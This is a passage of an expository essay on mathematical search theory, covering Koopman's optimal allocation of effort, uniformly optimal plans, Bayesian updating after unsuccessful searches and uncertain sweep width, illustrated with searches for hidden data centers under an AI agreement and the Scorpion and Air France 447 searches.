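Few rescue crews fly at random, but the Coast Guard suggests that the exponential may be the most realistic estimate even for those that fly parallel tracks. Part of the reason is navigation error. If a pilot strays from each planned track by a random distance, the chance of detecting a target at a given distance from the planned track is an average over all the places the aircraft might have been. This averaging makes the lateral range curve lower and wider but leaves the area under it, W, unchanged.

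The M-beta model, in which a sensor detects a fraction M of the targets within a fixed strip, shows why a low, wide curve matters. If the crew flies perfectly parallel tracks, and each pass gives an independent chance of detection, then once the strips on neighboring tracks meet or overlap,

P = 1 − (1 − M)^(C/M)

This has the same form as the expression for n random pieces of track, with C/M in place of n. At a coverage of 1, it gives 100 percent when M is 1, 75 percent when M is 0.5, and 68 percent when M is 0.25. As M shrinks further, the result approaches 63 percent. Careful spacing helps a sensor that detects nearly every target in a narrow strip, but does little for one that detects a small fraction of the targets in a wide strip.

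The Coast Guard's rule of thumb is to use the exponential once the standard deviation of the position error is as large as W. A calculation for the definite-range sensor at a coverage of 1 supports this. If the aircraft strays from each track independently, by normally distributed amounts, the probability of detection falls from 100 percent to about 89 percent when the standard deviation is a fifth of W, 76 percent when it is half of W, and 69 percent when it equals W. Braga put the threshold at about a fifth of W, which looks much too low.

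Better navigation removes only part of the error, because detection depends on the distance between the searcher and the target. An aircraft with satellite navigation can hold its course almost exactly while the raft it is looking for drifts by an unknown amount. Conditions also change during a search. In Coast Guard experiments, worsening conditions reduced W and also seemed to flatten the lateral range curve. At one point planners received two detection functions, the inverse cube for ideal conditions and the exponential for poor ones, with rather vague advice on how to choose between them.

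The exponential is also convenient because it takes the same form for eyes, radar and sonar, so planners can use one method to allocate effort with all of them. But Morse warned against treating it as an excuse for careless flying. Parallel tracks find more for the same effort if the crew can keep to them, and even random tracks need a fair amount of planning to cover an area evenly.

A satellite search for data centers has much less of this disorder. The operator knows which ground each image covers, and buildings don't move. If one set of images covers the whole country and analysts recognize a fraction M of the hidden data centers in them, the probability of detection is M. The exponential becomes relevant only if the analysts examine more sets and each one gives them a fresh chance of recognizing what they missed before.

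### When the exponential is too optimistic

Braga called the exponential a lower bound on the effectiveness of a search, and Koopman thought all actual situations fell between it and the perfect sweep. If they were right, a planner who used the exponential would never overestimate a search's effectiveness. The Coast Guard points out that Koopman's claim leaves out systematic errors, which are common. Crews looking for a drifting object often fly patterns designed for a motionless one. If a crew works east across water that is also drifting east, it searches some of the water more thoroughly than planned and never reaches the rest.

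Any place the searcher never searches has the same effect. Suppose the aircraft in the example cannot enter a fifth of the area, perhaps because of a military exclusion zone, and the target is as likely to be there as anywhere else. The crew flies its 1,000 kilometers at random over the remaining 8,000 square kilometers, where the coverage is 1.25 and the probability of detection is 71 percent. The probability over the whole area is then 0.8 × 0.71, or 57 percent, compared with the 63 percent given by the exponential law.

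The error grows as the search goes on. After 15 hours the exponential formula gives a 95 percent chance of detection, but the true chance is 78 percent and can never exceed 80 percent. A planner who relied on the formula would estimate a 5 percent chance of having missed the target, when the true chance is 22 percent.

A search can also fall short when several looks fail for the same reason. Forrest wrote the probability that at least one of n looks succeeds as

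P = 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…(1 − gₙ)

where each g is the probability that a look succeeds given that all the earlier ones have failed. In this form the formula is exact and doesn't require the looks to be independent. The exponential follows only if earlier failures leave the later chances unchanged. Often they don't, because a failure is itself a sign that the target is hard to see.

Suppose that analysts recognize 60 percent of hidden data centers in one set of satellite images. If every new set gave them an independent 60 percent chance of recognizing each data center, they would find 94 percent after three sets. But perhaps they missed the other 40 percent because the owners had disguised those buildings too well to be recognized in any image of that kind. The total would then stay at 60 percent however many sets they examined. The truth is probably between these extremes, and planners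 can represent it with a mixture of easy and hard targets instead of a single exponential.

Adding analysts may not help much either. If they all learned from the same photographs of known data centers, they will tend to overlook the same unfamiliar designs. A different method, such as an inspector's visit or a check of electricity records, is more likely to give the searchers an independent chance of finding the data center, because a disguise that hides it in photographs may not hide its electricity use.

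## Dividing limited effort among possible locations

The random search law gives the chance of finding a target in one area. A planner with several areas and too little effort to search them all thoroughly must also decide how much effort to spend in each.

Suppose investigators are sure that a hidden facility is in one of three provinces of equal size. They assign probabilities of 0.6 to the coast, 0.3 to the plain and 0.1 to the mountains. They have two units of effort, and each unit raises the coverage of one province by 1. They could put all their effort into the coast, divide it in proportion to the probabilities, or divide it equally. Koopman found a division that gives a higher probability of finding the facility than any of these.

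### Koopman's problem

Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, asked how best to split limited effort between two related tasks. In a talk that year, which became his 1957 article, he presented the search problem as a natural extension of that question.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the target is in region i, and fᵢ the effort the searcher spends there. Under the random search law, the searcher finds a target in region i with probability 1 − e^(−fᵢ). The probability of success is therefore

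P = Σ pᵢ(1 − e^(−fᵢ))

where Σ means the sum over all regions. Each term is a probability of containment multiplied by a probability of detection. Koopman's problem is to make P as large as possible when the efforts have to add up to a fixed total F and none can be negative.

The solution uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximizing a quantity when some total is fixed. Imagine that the searcher pays a charge m, measured in probability, for every unit of effort. The searcher maximizes

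Σ pᵢ(1 − e^(−fᵢ)) − m(Σ fᵢ − F)

and then adjusts m until the efforts add up to F. Setting the derivative with respect to fᵢ to zero gives

pᵢe^(−fᵢ) = m, so fᵢ = ln(pᵢ/m)

The expression pᵢe^(−fᵢ) is the return on effort in region i, or the rate at which extra effort there raises the probability of success. It starts at pᵢ and falls as the search goes on. If pᵢ is less than m, the formula gives a negative effort, which means that even the first moment of searching there would cost more than it gained. The searcher then skips the region, and fᵢ = 0. If n regions receive some effort, adding up their efforts gives the value of m:

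ln m = (Σ ln pᵢ − F)/n

where the sum now covers only those n regions.

For the three provinces, trying n = 3 gives m = 0.135 and an effort of −0.30 in the mountains. That is impossible, so the planner drops the mountains and tries again. (The compact formula in Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, a survey of the field, omits this step.) With n = 2, m is 0.156, the coast gets 1.35 units and the plain 0.65. Since 0.156 is more than 0.1, leaving out the mountains was correct. The probability of success is 0.588:

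| Plan | Coast | Plain | Mountains | Probability of success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Koopman's optimum | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.588 |
| In proportion to probability | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.573 |
| Everything on the coast | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.519 |
| Equal split | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.487 |

No transfer of effort can improve on the optimum. Moving a little from the coast to the mountains would lose 0.156 per unit of effort and gain only 0.1. Moving some from the coast to the plain would lower the return on the plain below 0.156 and raise the return on the coast above it, so the loss would exceed the gain.

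The proportional plan would need about 5 percent more effort to match the optimum, and the equal split would need 33 percent more. A planner whose allocation is roughly right therefore gets most of the benefit, and the exact formula adds little in this case.

### Searching where the next unit adds most

The same solution follows from always searching where the next bit of effort adds most to the probability of success. The return per unit of effort starts at 0.6 on the coast, 0.3 on the plain and 0.1 in the mountains, so the investigators begin on the coast. After 0.69 units, the return there has fallen to 0.3, and they start dividing their effort equally between the coast and the plain, which keeps the two returns level. Both returns reach 0.1 when total effort reaches 2.89 units. The investigators then add the mountains and divide any further effort equally among all three provinces.

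| Total effort | Coast | Plain | Mountains | Success, optimum | Success, proportional | Success, equal split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.385 | 0.358 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.487 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.14 | 0.04 | 0.711 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.811 |

Until total effort reaches 2.89 units, the chance that the facility is on the coast and the investigators have missed it is above 0.1, so another look at the coast is worth more than a first look at the mountains.

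Under the optimal plan, once the investigators are searching both the coast and the plain, the total effort spent on the coast stays 0.69 units ahead. In a long search, the optimal plan therefore comes to resemble an equal split, with slightly more effort for the likelier provinces. The proportional plan instead gives the coast twice the plain's effort however long the search lasts.

Morse gave formulas for any number of regions. They imply that once the searcher has entered every region, knowledge of the location is worth a fixed amount of effort, which is 0.72 units in this example. An equal split of 5.72 units does as well as the best division of 5, and an equal split of 20.72 does as well as the best division of 20, so good information about the location matters most when effort is scarce.

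The multiplier m also helps in setting the budget, because it measures how much a little more effort would raise the probability of success. At two units of effort, another tenth of a unit would raise it by about 1.5 percentage points. A planner can compare that gain with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

A planner can do all this by hand for three provinces. For maps with many cells, *The Theory of Search* (Charnes and Cooper, 1958) treats the allocation as a convex programming problem, in which a plan is the best overall if no small change can improve it. Planners could therefore adapt methods already in use for linear programming.

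### Regions of different size and difficulty

Real provinces differ in area, and a sensor may work better in some than in others. Let region i have area Aᵢ and sweep width Wᵢ, and let the searcher fly Lᵢ kilometers of track there. The coverage is WᵢLᵢ/Aᵢ, and the first kilometer of track adds about pᵢWᵢ/Aᵢ to the probability of success. Repeating the derivation gives

Lᵢ = (Aᵢ/Wᵢ) × ln(pᵢWᵢ/(Aᵢm))

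or zero where pᵢWᵢ/Aᵢ is less than m. The searcher therefore ranks regions by probability per square kilometer, multiplied by sweep width, and not by probability alone.

In an example from Morse, the target has a 0.4 probability of being in a fifth of the search area and a 0.6 probability of being in the rest. Assume that the whole area is 10,000 square kilometers and the sweep width is the same everywhere. The small region is less likely to hold the target, but a square kilometer there is almost three times as likely to hold it as one elsewhere. In a random search, all the effort goes to the small region until the searcher has effectively swept 1,960 square kilometers. With enough effort to sweep 5,000 square kilometers, the small region gets slightly more than half, and the probability of success is 0.45, compared with 0.39 if the effort is spread evenly. For a lookout flying accurate parallel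 tracks, Morse's charts give a similar division, with 47 percent of the effort in the small region.

Differences in how hard locations are to search can reverse the order in which an analyst should search them. Suppose a facility has a 0.6 probability of being in an industrial district of 2,000 square kilometers and a 0.4 probability of being in 10,000 square kilometers of countryside. The analyst has to rule out so many similar buildings in the district that the effective search rate is only 20 square kilometers an hour, compared with 200 in the countryside. The first hour of searching adds about 0.006 to the probability of success in the district and 0.008 in the countryside. The analyst should therefore spend the first 14 hours on the countryside, even though it is less likely to hold the facility and is five times as large. After that, the analyst should spend two hours on the district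 for every hour on the countryside. Out of 100 hours, the analyst would spend 57 on the district.

The theory also covers locations that vary continuously. Planners often assume a circular normal distribution, in which the target is most likely to be near a central point, such as a ship's last reported position, and its probability density falls off in a bell shape in every direction. If σ is the standard deviation and E the area that the searcher can effectively sweep, the best plan gives a place at distance r from the center a coverage of

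√(E/(πσ²)) − r²/(2σ²)

and ignores all places where this is negative. Let σ be 10 kilometers and E be 1,257 square kilometers. The searcher covers a disc with a radius of 20 kilometers, with a coverage of 2 at the center falling to zero at the edge, and succeeds with probability 0.59. Four times the effort only doubles the area of the disc, because much of the extra effort goes over the middle again, and the probability rises to 0.91.

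In *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, Hong (2022) suspects that the circular normal distribution is popular because its formulas are convenient. Planners who know that a current drifts in a complicated pattern should include this in the probability map, even if they then need a computer to find the best plan.

All these solutions assume that the searcher can put any amount of effort anywhere. Kronz (1971), in *Effects of the Response Process in Search Models with False Detections*, a report for the US Navy, points out that taken literally this requires a detector that sees only one point at a time and moves infinitely fast. The approximation is reasonable if the sensor's range is short compared with the distances over which the probabilities change, and if the search lasts much longer than a trip across the area. An analyst can switch between images of distant provinces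 in seconds, but inspectors who need a day to travel between provinces would have to count that day as part of the search effort.

### Other detection functions

De Guenin considered the exponential law fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit elsewhere, and in 1961 he extended Koopman's result to other detection functions. Let b(f) be the probability of detecting a target after spending effort f where it is, and let b′(f) be the slope of that function. The best plan satisfies

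pᵢb′(fᵢ) = m

in every region that gets some effort, and pᵢb′(0) is no greater than m in the others. Koopman's solution is the special case in which b′(f) = e^(−f).

Applying this condition to the three provinces, with two units of effort, shows how much the detection function matters:

| Detection function | Coast | Plain | Mountains | Probability of success | Effort at which the mountains enter |
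|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parallel tracks, definite-range sensor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Parallel tracks, inverse cube sensor | 1.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.73 | 2.69 |
| Random search | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.89 |

With the definite-range sensor, whose returns don't diminish until it has covered a whole province, the searcher finishes the coast, then the plain, then the mountains, and never goes back. With the other two detection functions, the searcher does better to leave the coast before finishing it and come back later.

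Equal returns guarantee the best plan only if returns diminish, although De Guenin's abstract describes a method that assumes nothing about the form of the detection function. Suppose inspectors must learn their way around a site before they get much done, so that their chance of detection is the square of the effort, up to one unit. If two sites are equally likely and the inspectors have one unit of effort, an equal split gives equal returns at both sites but a probability of success of 0.25, the lowest of any way to divide the full unit. Using the whole unit at one site gives 0.5.

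The problem is milder for Morse's radar, which works best some distance to the side. Several levels of effort can satisfy the condition, so the planner has to compare the resulting plans.

### Plans that are best at every moment

Koopman's solution gives the best division of a known total of effort, but searches often end early or gain extra time. A uniformly optimal plan schedules effort so that the probability of success is as high as possible at every moment, given that effort already used cannot be taken back. Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) built on 1964 work by the mathematician V. I. Arkin and made such plans central to search theory.

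The three-province search has a uniformly optimal plan, which is to search the coast alone, then the coast and plain, then all three provinces. As the total effort grows, the best amount to spend in each province never decreases, so the effort already spent still fits the best plan for the larger total. Hong gives two reasons to want such a plan. It makes an early success as likely as possible, which saves money, and it remains the best plan if someone cuts the budget halfway through. It also minimizes the average time to find the target. The Coast Guard's planning software, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System, and its predecessor are both based on this idea.

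For separate regions, a uniformly optimal plan exists if each detection function starts at zero, rises continuously and has diminishing returns. Kronz gives a case in which no such plan exists because one detection function is discontinuous and lacks diminishing returns. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in an open yard or a sealed bunker. If the target is in the yard, the inspectors' chance of detecting it rises steadily and reaches certainty after one day of searching. If it is in the bunker, their chance stays at zero until they have searched for half a day, then jumps to certainty.

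If the inspectors have less than half a day, they should spend it all in the yard. After 0.4 days there, they will have a 0.2 chance of success, compared with none in the bunker. If they have exactly half a day, they should spend it all in the bunker, which gives them a 0.5 chance instead of 0.25. A team that has already spent 0.4 days in the yard can't do this, because only 0.1 days remain. No schedule is best for both 0.4 and 0.5 days, so the inspectors need to know in advance how long they will have.

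If the searcher can divide effort continuously over an area, the conditions are weaker. The detection function must start at zero, increase and be continuous from the right, so that any jump takes effect as soon as the effort reaches the required level, but returns need not diminish. Suppose the bunker were instead a large tract of land where each hectare needed the same thorough search. The inspectors could finish a tenth of it in a twentieth of a day and gain a tenth of its probability, so they would do best to start with the tract whatever their deadline.

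Time spent checking look-alikes can also rule out a uniformly optimal plan. Stone and J. A. Stanshine studied searches in which the searcher must stop to investigate each contact. According to Kronz, they showed that no single plan maximizes the chance of finding and identifying the target for every amount of total time, and they minimized the average time instead.

Look-alikes can make it better to start in the less likely place. Morse reports a case that James Dobbie solved in 1973. The search area has two equal halves, and one look-alike is known to be somewhere in the likelier half. Checking a detected object takes as much effort as covering the whole area once. The searcher should start in the less likely half unless the probability that the real target is in the likelier half exceeds 0.64. A planner who ignored the effort of checking would always start in the likelier half.

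Maximizing the probability of detection is not always the right goal. The INFORMS profile of Stone gives the example of a person who may be in a raft or in the water. Searching for the raft first would probably give the best chance of finding the person, but searching the water first gives a better chance of finding them alive.

Other researchers have counted a search as successful if the searcher either finds the target or correctly guesses its region afterward. By that definition, the investigators in the three-province example should leave the coast unsearched and guess it if they find nothing elsewhere. Dividing the two units of effort between the plain and the mountains gives them a 0.87 probability of success, compared with 0.74 if they followed Koopman's plan and guessed the coast after finding nothing. This works only because they are certain that a facility exists.

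### Koopman and Stone on subjective probabilities

Investigators can measure a sensor's performance in repeated trials, but the 0.6 probability assigned to the coast is a judgment about a single facility. In the INFORMS profile, Stone recalled that Koopman had objected to such subjective probabilities, but Stone did not come to share the objection.

The profile doesn't give Koopman's reasons. A common argument for his position is that a probability should describe how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. A navy that has logged hundreds of submarine sightings can estimate where the next submarine is likely to be. Nobody has a comparable record of hidden data centers, and the ones investigators find may be in different kinds of places from the ones that stay hidden.

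Stone's reply, that the theory is hard to apply without them, is convincing for planning. A searcher who refuses to state probabilities still has to send the aircraft somewhere, and an equal split is the best plan only for someone who thinks the provinces are equally likely. Stone also had some evidence from the 1970s, when his firm built a planning system for aircraft hunting submarines in the Pacific. For a time crews used both the new system and the old manual method, and he said that searches planned with the system were about twice as likely to detect the submarine. That comparison tested the whole system, including its treatment of moving targets, so it doesn't show how good the location probabilities were.

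A probability of success of 0.588 depends on how well the sensors work, which is a matter of fact, and on where the searcher believes a data center is likely to be, which is a matter of opinion. Someone who doesn't share that opinion has no reason to accept the number.

### True and subjective detection probability

Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, distinguishes subjective from true detection probability. The subjective probability is Koopman's P, an average over all the places where the target might be. The true probability is the chance of detecting the target where it actually is, and depends only on the sensor and the effort spent there. Hong assumes that the searcher knows the detection function exactly.

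Under Koopman's plan for two units, the true detection probability is 0.74 if the facility is on the coast, 0.48 if it is on the plain and zero if it is in the mountains. Weighting these by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.588, but none of the three is close to that figure. The equal split gives 0.487 wherever the facility is. An owner who could predict Koopman's plan would build in the mountains.

Under Hong's main theorem, if a searcher chooses a probability distribution for the target's location and follows the uniformly optimal plan for it, some other distribution would have led to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment, and so a shorter true average time to find the target. The theorem requires the cost of searching to be proportional to effort, and the detection function to start at zero and have a continuous, positive and strictly decreasing slope.

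For separate regions, the theorem also requires that the original plan not put all its effort in the right region. Either some other region must also have a higher probability than the right one, or the right one must rank highest and the searcher must have enough effort from the start to search elsewhere too. For a continuous area, Hong needs none of these extra conditions.

For separate regions, the proof raises the probability of the region that contains the target. If the target is in the mountains, the proof swaps the probabilities of the coast and the mountains. The new plan puts as much effort into the mountains as the old one put into the coast, so it does better. If the target is in the likeliest region, the proof raises that region's probability further. The searcher would have to know where the target was to make either change. The theorem shows that no choice of distribution can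 guarantee the best actual result, but it gives no way to choose a better distribution.

Hong's 2025 paper left open whether any plan could maximize the true detection probability at every moment. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) concludes that the problem is unsolvable, because the only such plan puts all the effort at the target's actual location from the start, and nobody can draw it up without already knowing where the target is.

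The 2026 paper also proves that the true and subjective detection probabilities are equal at all times if the location distribution is uniform and the detection function is the same everywhere. In other cases they can differ throughout the search, and a plan with a lower subjective probability can have a higher true one. In one example with two regions, the searcher assigns a probability of 2/3 to the region that holds the target. A searcher who assigned it 0.8 would put more effort there. With two units of effort, the plan based on 0.8 has a true detection probability of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the plan based on 2/3. If the target had been in the other region, these probabilities would have been 0.26 and 0.48.

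Hong next considers experts who disagree about where the target is. Planners usually average the experts' distributions and find the best plan for the average, but they could instead find the best plan for each expert and average the plans. Averaging the distributions always gives a subjective probability of finding the target that is at least as high, but Hong shows that averaging the plans can give a higher true probability. In his two-region example, one expert gives the first region a probability of 0.99, the other gives it 0.17, and the planner puts three-quarters of the weight on the first expert.

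With six units of effort, the results are:

| Method | True probability if the target is in the first region | True probability if it is in the second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average the distributions | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Average the plans | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Averaging the plans gives the confident expert more influence. Compared with the usual method, this gains a little if that expert is right and loses much more if the expert is wrong, so the example is a weak reason to abandon that method. Hong's second example, for a continuous area, mistakenly treats a weighted mixture of two normal distributions as a normal distribution.

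Hong shows that as search effort grows without limit, the true detection probability of a uniformly optimal plan approaches 1, provided that the target lies somewhere the searcher considered possible and that enough effort at any place makes detection there practically certain. Hong's 2022 paper stated a similar theorem for the subjective probability without the last condition, but that condition is needed there too, because analysts may be unable to see through some disguises however many images they examine.

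The probability of detection can also approach 1 slowly where the searcher's judgment was poor. Under the optimal plan for the three provinces, a facility in the mountains has a 90 percent chance of detection only after 9.8 units of effort, compared with 6.9 under an equal split. If the searcher gave the true location zero probability, the chance of detection stays at zero. According to Hong, the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, began with a model that left out the aircraft's true location.

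States that disagree about where a rival would hide a data center could still agree on how well a search covered each region. The searchers could therefore publish the regional figures (0.74 for the coast, 0.48 for the plain and zero for the mountains) alongside the overall 0.588. A government that assigned probabilities of 0.1 to the coast, 0.3 to the plain and 0.6 to the mountains could then calculate from its own probabilities that the search had only a 0.22 chance of success.

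## What an unsuccessful search shows

The investigators in the three-province example were sure that a hidden facility existed, so finding nothing could only change their view of where it was. A government checking whether a rival is keeping an AI agreement does not know whether a hidden facility exists. It might think there is a 0.2 probability that the rival has one undeclared data center, and it needs to know how much an unsuccessful search should lower that probability.

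### The probability that a target exists

Let r be the probability, before the search, that a target exists, and let P be the probability that the search finds a target that exists. A search finds nothing if there is no target, which has probability 1 − r, or if the searchers miss a target that exists, which has probability r(1 − P). These add up to 1 − rP. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a target exists after the search has found nothing is

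r(1 − P)/(1 − rP)

Koopman's best plan for two units of effort had a P of 0.588. With r = 0.2, an unsuccessful search under that plan lowers the probability that a facility exists to about 0.093. In 1,000 such cases, 200 rivals would have a facility, and the searchers would find about 118 of them. The other 882 or so searches would find nothing, but a facility would exist in about 82 of those cases.

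The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a facility exists start at 1 to 4, or 0.25, and finding nothing multiplies them by 1 − P, or 0.412. Every government that accepts this value of P should use the same multiplier, whatever probability it started with. A government that started with a probability of 0.05 would end at 0.02, and one that started at 0.5 would end at 0.29. Lowering a probability of 0.5 to below 0.05 would take a P of about 0.95.

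Governments may also disagree about P, because it depends on where they expect the facility to be. The government that thought the mountains were the most likely location gave the same search only a 0.22 chance of success. If its initial suspicion was 0.2, the unsuccessful search would lower it to 0.16.

### Where a missed target is likely to be

Finding nothing also changes the probabilities of the possible locations. The planner multiplies each location's probability by the chance that the searchers would have missed a target there, then divides by the total probability of finding nothing:

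| Possibility | Probability before the search | Chance of finding nothing in this case | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facility on the coast | 0.120 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| Facility on the plain | 0.060 | 0.52 | 0.035 |
| Facility in the mountains | 0.020 | 1 | 0.023 |
| No facility | 0.800 | 1 | 0.907 |

The searchers never went to the mountains, so the probability of a facility there has risen slightly, although the probability of a facility anywhere has fallen by more than half. If a facility exists, the chance that it is in the mountains has risen from 10 percent to 24 percent. The coast and the plain end up as equally probable locations because Koopman's plan searches them until the next unit of effort would gain as much in one as in the other.

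The most likely location can remain the most likely after a failed search. In an example from Braga, the target has a 0.8 probability of being in one cell and 0.2 of being in another, and each look in the correct cell has a 0.6 chance of finding it. After one failed look in the more likely cell, the probability that the target is there is still about 0.62, so the searcher should look there again. A second failure lowers the probability to 0.39, so the searcher should look in the other cell next.

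The U.S. Coast Guard advises planners who have reached a high cumulative probability of success without finding anything to consider whether they are looking in the wrong place. That is sound advice when someone is known to be missing, but for a government that began with r = 0.2, the most likely explanation is that there was no hidden data center to find.

Planners made such updates at sea during the search for the submarine *Scorpion*. Richardson and Stone (1971) report in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* that they frequently recalculated how thoroughly the searchers had covered each cell of the sea floor. They used the results to revise the location distribution and recommend where to search next. They measured overall progress by averaging the cell figures, weighted by the original location probabilities. This average is the same quantity as P.

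### The silent beacons of Flight 447

A planner who overestimates how well a sensor works will wrongly rule out the places it has searched. This happened after an Air France airliner crashed in the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Its two flight recorders carried beacons that should have sent out sound signals under water. For 31 days, two ships listened along the aircraft's intended route and heard nothing. A sonar search in August 2009, in an area the ships had not covered, also failed, as did another in the spring of 2010.

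In July 2010, French accident investigators asked a team that included Lawrence Stone, who had worked on the *Scorpion* search, to combine all this evidence in one probability map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The team drew 75,000 possible wreck locations from a prior distribution, all within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. For each failed search, they multiplied each location's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

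The team was cautious about how well the searches had worked. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. This delay seemed so unlikely that the team assigned a 0.7 probability that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Finding nothing in a place could therefore reduce that place's weight by at most 30 percent before rescaling, however thoroughly the crews had covered it. The team also capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.9, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches.

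Records of earlier crashes suggested that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the beacons survived or failed independently, ships passing within 1,730 meters had a 0.92 probability of hearing at least one. If the beacons always survived or failed together, the probability was 0.72. The team gave the second assumption three times the weight of the first and used the weighted average of 0.77, so each location the ships had covered kept 23 percent of its weight.

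Because of doubts about the beacons, the team drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. A new sonar search found the wreck in April 2011, after one week. It lay in a high-probability part of that map, in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal.

The silence could have been misleading because both beacons might have failed. The team's figures imply a 0.16 probability that they had. If the wreck was within range, the chance of hearing nothing was 0.23, so dead beacons would account for about 70 percent of such silences. Stone and colleagues later concluded that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together, which would have given each possible location its own probability that the beacons had worked.

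### Searching with an uncertain sweep width

A planner may be unsure where a sensor's performance falls within a range of values, whereas a beacon either works or fails. Kishi and Tatsuno (1981), in *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, trace interest in this problem to the *Scorpion* search, for which a consultant wrote a memo on how to revise a sensor's estimated effectiveness after a failure. Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, developed the theory for a stationary target and a fixed but unknown sweep width.

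They described the planner's uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a probability distribution for positive quantities. Let a be the true sweep width divided by the planner's best estimate, so that a = 1 for a sensor that performs as expected. The distribution of a has mean 1, shape k and standard deviation 1/√k, so a small k means great uncertainty.

Let z be the nominal coverage, which is the coverage calculated from the estimated sweep width. The true coverage is az, so under the random search law the chance of missing the target is e^(−az). Averaging this over all possible values of a gives

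chance of missing = (1 + z/k)^(−k)

The case k = 1 is easy to check. The probability density of a is then e^(−a), and the integral of e^(−a) × e^(−az) from zero to infinity is 1/(1 + z). As k grows, the formula approaches the ordinary exponential, e^(−z).

| Nominal coverage | Chance of missing, known sweep width | Chance of missing, k = 4 | Chance of missing, k = 1 | Probability of existence after finding nothing (r = 0.2), known sweep width | Same, k = 1 |
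|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37% | 41% | 50% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% | 25% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 9% | 0.001% | 2.2% |

Uncertainty about the sweep width has little effect on a light search but a large effect on a thorough one. To reduce the chance of a miss to 1 percent, a planner who knows the sweep width needs a nominal coverage of 4.6. A planner who is uncertain of it needs 8.6 if k = 4 and 99 if k = 1.

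The average is high because the sensor is sometimes much worse than expected. At a nominal coverage of 10, a sensor that performs as expected almost never misses, and when k = 1, about 96 percent of misses come from sensors whose sweep width is less than 30 percent of the estimate.

It is hard to say which k is realistic. With k = 4, there is a 14 percent chance that the true sweep width is less than half the estimate, and with k = 1 the chance is 39 percent. Wartime radar fell well short of its manufacturers' claims, so a planner who relies on untested claims should lower the estimate as well as allow for uncertainty around it.

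At high coverage, the chance of a miss also depends on the shape of the sweep width's distribution near zero. Suppose a sensor is equally likely to have half or one and a half times the estimated sweep width. This distribution has the same mean and standard deviation as the gamma distribution with k = 4, but at a nominal coverage of 20 the chance of a miss is 0.002 percent, compared with 0.08 percent under the gamma. The gamma distribution gives simple formulas, but the planner still has to judge how likely the sensor is to be almost useless.

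A state with two hidden facilities normally runs a greater risk of discovery than a state with one, but the increase is smaller if the same sensor weakness helps hide both. With k = 1 and a nominal coverage of 3, the chance of missing both is about 6 percent if their detectability varies independently, and 14 percent if both depend on the same unknown sweep width.

### How uncertainty changes the search plan

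Richardson and Belkin derived formulas for the best search plan, the probability of detection over time and the average time to detection. They also claimed that greater uncertainty about sweep width makes the best plan spread outward more slowly from the most likely location. A later correction, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, proved that this is true only after the search has gone on for some time without success. Earlier in the search, greater uncertainty makes the plan spread faster.

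The earlier example of a circular normal distribution illustrates both effects. In that example, a searcher who knew the sweep width covered a disc with a radius of 20 kilometers. If k = 1, the radius should be 21.4 kilometers. With ten times the effort, the radius is 35.6 kilometers if the sweep width is known and 32.3 kilometers if k = 1.

Early in the search, a better-than-expected sensor would probably have found a target near the center already, so the searcher gains by moving outward. After a long unsuccessful search, the sensor is probably worse than expected, so the center has been searched less thoroughly than it seemed, and more of the effort should go back there.

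### Learning about the sensor from failure

If a target certainly exists, failing to find it lowers the expected value of a from 1 to 1/(1 + z/k). With k = 1 and a nominal coverage of z = 3, the planner should conclude that the sensor is probably only a quarter as good as expected.

The 1972 theory assumed that the target exists. Kishi and Tatsuno dropped that assumption and proved that continued failure to find the target lowers the probability that it exists. A year later, in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (1982), Tatsuno and Kisi (another spelling of Kishi) assumed that the target exists and proved that continued failure lowers the estimate of the sensor's ability.

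Without that assumption, the estimate of the sensor's ability may hardly change. For the government that began with r = 0.2, the same search lowers the expected value of a only to 0.96, because the absence of a facility would explain the result whether the sensor was good or bad. A long series of searches that find nothing therefore gives little information about whether the method works.

Kishi and Tatsuno proposed planting dummy targets in the search area. Each dummy gives off the same signals as the real target, and whenever the searchers find one, someone puts it back at a new random position. Suppose there are n dummies, and the searchers make j detections of them by the time nominal coverage reaches z. The chance that they would have missed a real target is then

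((k + nz)/(k + (n + 1)z))^(k + j)

With k = 1, a nominal coverage of 3 and no dummies, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of existence from 0.2 to 0.059. With one dummy, the probability falls to 0.026 if the searchers find the dummy three times, as an average sensor would, but only to 0.125 if they never find it.

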